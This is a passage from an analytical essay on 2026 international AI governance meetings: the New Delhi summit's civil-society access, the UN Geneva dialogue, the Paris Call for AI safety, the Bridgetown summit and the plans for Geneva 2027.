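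These observations are compatible because most of the 600,000 were visitors. They could walk round an exhibition or sit in on a talk, which is a real improvement on a closed meeting at a country house, but visiting gave them no part in drafting the declaration.

The programme is better evidence of who shaped the week. A critic quoted in The Federal's *India AI Impact Summit 2026, Delhi* analysed its 793 public events. Central and state government bodies helped organise about 40 per cent of them, and multinational companies and industry associations another 35 per cent. He concluded that the government and large technology companies had the power to set the agenda, and complained that civil society had no equivalent platform.

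If the two groups do not overlap, other organisers ran about a quarter of the events, or nearly 200. That is far more room than Bletchley offered to anyone outside government and industry, but still a small share for everybody else in a country of more than a billion people. The count also doesn't show which events ministers or executives attended.

Campaigners did use the opportunities they had. The Global Network Initiative, which brings companies and human rights groups together, held an AI governance meeting that the organisers recognised as an official satellite event (Global Network Initiative's *MAP AI February 17 Agenda* (2026)). The Indian group IT for Change (2026) held discussions on the sidelines, one of them with the Australian government. At another panel, speakers discussed how supposedly neutral AI reproduces existing inequalities, and asked for communities to have more control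 over data about them (Outlook India's *India AI Impact Summit 2026*). A session on women and work examined why women hold few of the visible, highly skilled jobs in AI (CUTS's *THE TALK* (2026)).

Tech Policy Press' *India's AI Impact Summit promises little more than spectacle* reported a rough keyword analysis of the agenda. Words such as "innovation", "growth" and "scale" appeared throughout, while "surveillance", "bias", "discrimination" and "caste" were mostly missing from the titles of high-level plenaries. Titles reflect what the organisers wanted to advertise, but they are weak evidence of what people went on to say, and some speakers at side events did discuss discrimination. The same article described participation by Indian civil society as relatively sparse, and linked this to shrinking freedom for human rights groups in India.

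Amnesty International, which had signed the open letter against Bletchley, repeated its complaint in stronger terms. It wrote in *AI Impact Summit failed to rein in destructive practices* (2026) that engagement with civil society and affected communities was "woefully absent from the start", and that governments were expanding mass surveillance. Its examples included predictive policing, biometric surveillance and automated welfare, according to JURIST's *India AI Impact Summit draws criticism* (2026). The first two had also appeared in the open letter. Unions seem to have played a smaller part in the criticism than in 2023.

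Tech Policy Press' *Multistakeholder promises and power gaps in global AI summits* may give the fairest assessment of participation. It credits the Indian organisers with creating more ways to take part, particularly for researchers and campaigners from the Majority World (the Global South). But it adds that people outside government and business still had little power over agendas and outcomes, and that the summits often resembled trade shows.

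Many critics in 2023 had assumed that a wider agenda and a more open event would bring affected people closer to the decisions. The New Delhi summit tested that assumption. It was open on a scale nobody had attempted before, but governments still made the decisions. The AI Now Institute, whose director had called for better summits in her speech at Bletchley, was by now asking of civil society, "Should we even engage?"

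### A forum for every state

The United Nations (UN) offered another way to address exclusion when it held the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Governments, companies, academics and civil society took part. Every member state has a place at the UN, whereas the organisers of a summit choose which countries to invite. Several thousand people from more than 170 countries attended, according to La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026).

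Secretary-General António Guterres later said that 111 of these countries had never taken part in any discussion on AI (allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026)). This cannot be literally true, because the UN has 193 members, which leaves at most 82 with earlier experience, and *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* (2026) counted representatives of more than 100 countries in New Delhi five months before. Guterres may have meant formal talks on governance. Even so, the dialogue clearly included many governments that had not been at Bletchley, Seoul or Paris.

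The dialogue covered both kinds of risk. allAfrica's *Global Push for AI Governance Amid Warnings of 'Catastrophic Harm'* (2026) described the central question as whether AI could benefit everyone safely and fairly without causing catastrophic harm. Rebecca Finlay of the Partnership on AI, who had chaired a roundtable at Bletchley, helped to lead the discussion of safe and secure AI. She wrote afterwards in *We co-led the UN’s dialogue on safe and secure AI* (2026) that the risks were "at our front door". A discussion of severe risks therefore had a leader from outside government, although her organisation works closely with the industry.

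Some governments wanted the UN to be more open. The Swiss minister Albert Rösti, speaking for the Freedom Online Coalition, a group of about 40 countries, asked for a "genuinely multi-stakeholder" process, in the words of Swissinfo's *Swiss minister calls for 'genuinely multi-stakeholder' process in AI governance* (2026). He said that the UN should set an example in its own practices, and named arbitrary surveillance and disinformation among the threats. A forum that admits every state also admits those that spy on their own citizens, so citizens need a place in it even when all governments have one.

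In a paper released on 22 November, the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI addressed a risk that doesn't fit neatly into either side of the 2023 argument. AI models perform far worse, and can be less safe, in many languages, from African languages to Caribbean creoles. The panel recommended that countries test systems in their own languages to find out where they fail. A safeguard that stops a model from helping with a poison in English may not work in Yoruba, and a model that gives sound medical advice in English may give bad advice in Haitian Creole. Local testing would catch both problems.

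### The Paris Call

Severe risks returned to the top of the diplomatic agenda in September. On the 21st, leaders of more than 20 countries called for stronger human control over the most advanced systems. President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway had drafted the text, the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models. France did not sign (headline of Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA*). Two days later, at a UN Security Council meeting on AI, Guterres warned that the world could not afford "a race to the bottom on AI safety" (Jamaica Gleaner's *UN chief urges global AI cooperation* (2026)).

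President Emmanuel Macron then produced his own text, the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026). On 9 November about 50 people joined a meeting at the Élysée Palace, many of them by video, including Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Macron said AI posed "real risks to our collective security" (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*). The Paris Call names loss of control as one of the dangers, although Macron's 2025 summit had left it off the agenda.

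Six countries signed on the first day: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. Ten companies also signed, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. The list published the next day in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) added Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone but left out one of the ten companies, Sakana AI. By 23 November Macron was claiming 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign at the start, although the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the meeting.

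Britain had refused to sign the 2025 Paris statement partly because the statement neglected security. This later text was almost entirely about security. Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026) reported that the British government wanted international AI standards on the agenda of the G20 group of large economies in 2027.

The signatories made three sets of commitments:

- **Evaluation.** They would build a common framework for testing frontier models and managing their risks, publish findings that are not sensitive in a standard format, and set up a shared public repository.
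- **Responsibility.** Developers would disclose known risks, support independent testing "where appropriate", and keep the means to shut down their models, including during training and internal use.
- **Warning.** Governments and companies would share information about serious incidents, and governments would offer whistleblowers a confidential and protected way to raise concerns.

The Paris Call, which leading developers have signed, includes independent testing and legal liability. Civil-society participants had demanded both in their communiqué at Bletchley, but they wanted them written into law. The French safety group CeSIA complained that the Paris Call lacked teeth, and Stanciuc noted that it set no shared limits on risk. Ministers in Seoul had planned to agree thresholds for severe risks by February 2025, but still had none in November 2026.

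In the passage on liability, governments recognised a need to clarify who is responsible for "large-scale damages", both to protect those affected and to offer AI companies legal certainty. A worker unfairly dismissed by software has not suffered large-scale damage, and the Paris Call does not list bias, discrimination, privacy or job losses among the risks. It is narrower on these subjects than the Bletchley Declaration was.

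Macron did address one present harm separately a day later, when his office published a charter on making AI safer for children (Élysée's *Charte d’engagement pour une intelligence artificielle plus sûre pour les enfants* (2026)). The British government had argued in 2023 for handling different harms in different places, and France was now doing much the same.

The Paris Call had civil society signatories, but none was a union, a consumer group or a human rights organisation. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists four: three AI safety organisations (Yoshua Bengio's LawZero, SaferAI and AI Safety Connect) and Ifri, a French institute of international relations.

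Outside the official meetings, unions and safety campaigners had moved closer together. Endorsers of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), a March text on keeping humans in charge of AI, included the AFL-CIO's technology institute, the American Federation of Teachers and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, along with the Future of Life Institute, ControlAI and Pause AI. In 2023 the AFL-CIO had signed a letter calling existential risk speculative, while Pause AI, which took that risk seriously, had protested at the gates of Bletchley. "Keeping humans in charge" can refer to a worker's job as well as humanity's survival, which probably made the alliance easier. Even so, the alliance gave governments less reason to treat the two concerns as competing.

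### Bridgetown and the call for a global framework

On 23 November the UN and Barbados held a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown. Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026) had put expected attendance at about 150. More than 250 people attended, from governments, companies, safety bodies, universities and civil society, according to Xinhua's Chinese-language report.

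Guterres asked countries to develop a multilateral framework for managing AI risks within a year and to back it with independent oversight (Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026)). The framework would include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, basic transparency and help for countries that could not afford to apply it. His technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, had said beforehand that countries could use it to build their own safety systems, and that it was "not a treaty" and "not regulation".

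That makes the proposal easier to accept and limits what it could do. It also needs support from the countries where the largest developers are based. In September President Trump had brought top executives together to sign an agreement that relied mainly on self-regulation, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026). The same article reported that figures linked to Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX had urged slowing AI development, while the heads of Nvidia and Meta wanted to press on. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to do most of the persuading.

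The hosts in Bridgetown connected safety and development better than anyone had in New Delhi. Prime Minister Mia Mottley argued that the two were inseparable, because a country that cannot understand and supervise AI systems cannot protect its people. Gill's figures support her argument. High-income countries have 500 teams for responding to computer security incidents and low-income countries have six, although an attack that uses a frontier model can reach a bank in either.

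Mottley also wanted small states to have some power over the companies. She agreed that a developer should pay if its AI agent hacked a Barbadian bank, and that Barbados needed a "kill switch" to block a developer's models in a crisis. The Paris Call leaves the means of shutdown with developers, but Mottley wanted the terms of sale to give the customer a switch. Macron suggested by video that companies should have to accept the Paris principles before selling in a market. If enough governments required this, the voluntary text would become nearly compulsory.

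The meeting's own document, the Bridgetown Call to Action, asked governments, companies and foundations to invest more in the Global South's ability to build and manage AI. Participants also proposed that countries share regional pools of the specialised chips AI needs. Finland's transport and communications ministry summed up the day as a call for well-governed AI with more evenly shared benefits, according to Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety*.

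Severe risks were therefore back on the agenda in forums with quite different participants. At the Élysée, governments and developers discussed them with a few specialists. In Bridgetown, they came up alongside unequal access, and Guterres complained that AI was moving power from states to "a small number of companies and persons". Amba Kak had said something similar to a smaller audience at Bletchley.

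### Geneva in 2027

The next summit in the series will take place in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, with the theme "Bridging Innovation and Trust". *Geneva AI Summit 2027*, a page from the Swiss communications office BAKOM, lists its two priorities as AI's contribution to prosperity and its "trustworthy, responsible and safe use". The word "safe" has thus returned to the description of a summit, though as one of three adjectives in the second priority. Fabiola Gianotti, who ran the physics laboratory CERN from 2016 to 2025, is in charge of carrying out the plans.

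Rights have become less prominent as the plans have developed. In November 2025 the plan was to make human and fundamental rights one focus, according to Switzerland Global Enterprise's *Switzerland plans AI summit in Geneva in 2027* (2025). Neither of the two priorities set in August 2026 mentions them. Rösti's speech in July suggests that Swiss ministers still care about rights, and they may consider rights part of "trustworthy".

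The Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) lists civil society among the intended participants. Outside groups could also comment earlier than they could before Bletchley. The foundation ICT4Peace and a Zurich AI conference held a roundtable with Swiss officials in April 2026, more than a year before the summit, and collected 55 written submissions. The roundtable was by invitation only, and the French consultation had drawn far more people. But Swiss officials heard from these groups four months before ministers settled the priorities, whereas British officials held their preparatory events after publishing the objectives.

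The Swiss government expects to spend nearly 6 million francs on the summit and has also barred sponsors from influencing its strategy, official agenda or political results, according to ICTjournal's *Le Conseil fédéral fixe le cap du Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). The rule addresses part of the complaint about corporate capture, but it does not cover influence that companies get without paying, for example because governments need their cooperation to test models. Alanoca and Okolo write that advocates want the Geneva summit to correct the course set in New Delhi.

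The United Arab Emirates will host the summit after that, in 2028 (Digital Watch's *Geneva to host 2027 global AI summit*). Guterres's one-year deadline falls in November 2027, five months after the Geneva summit, which is therefore one of the few chances ministers still have to shape the framework.
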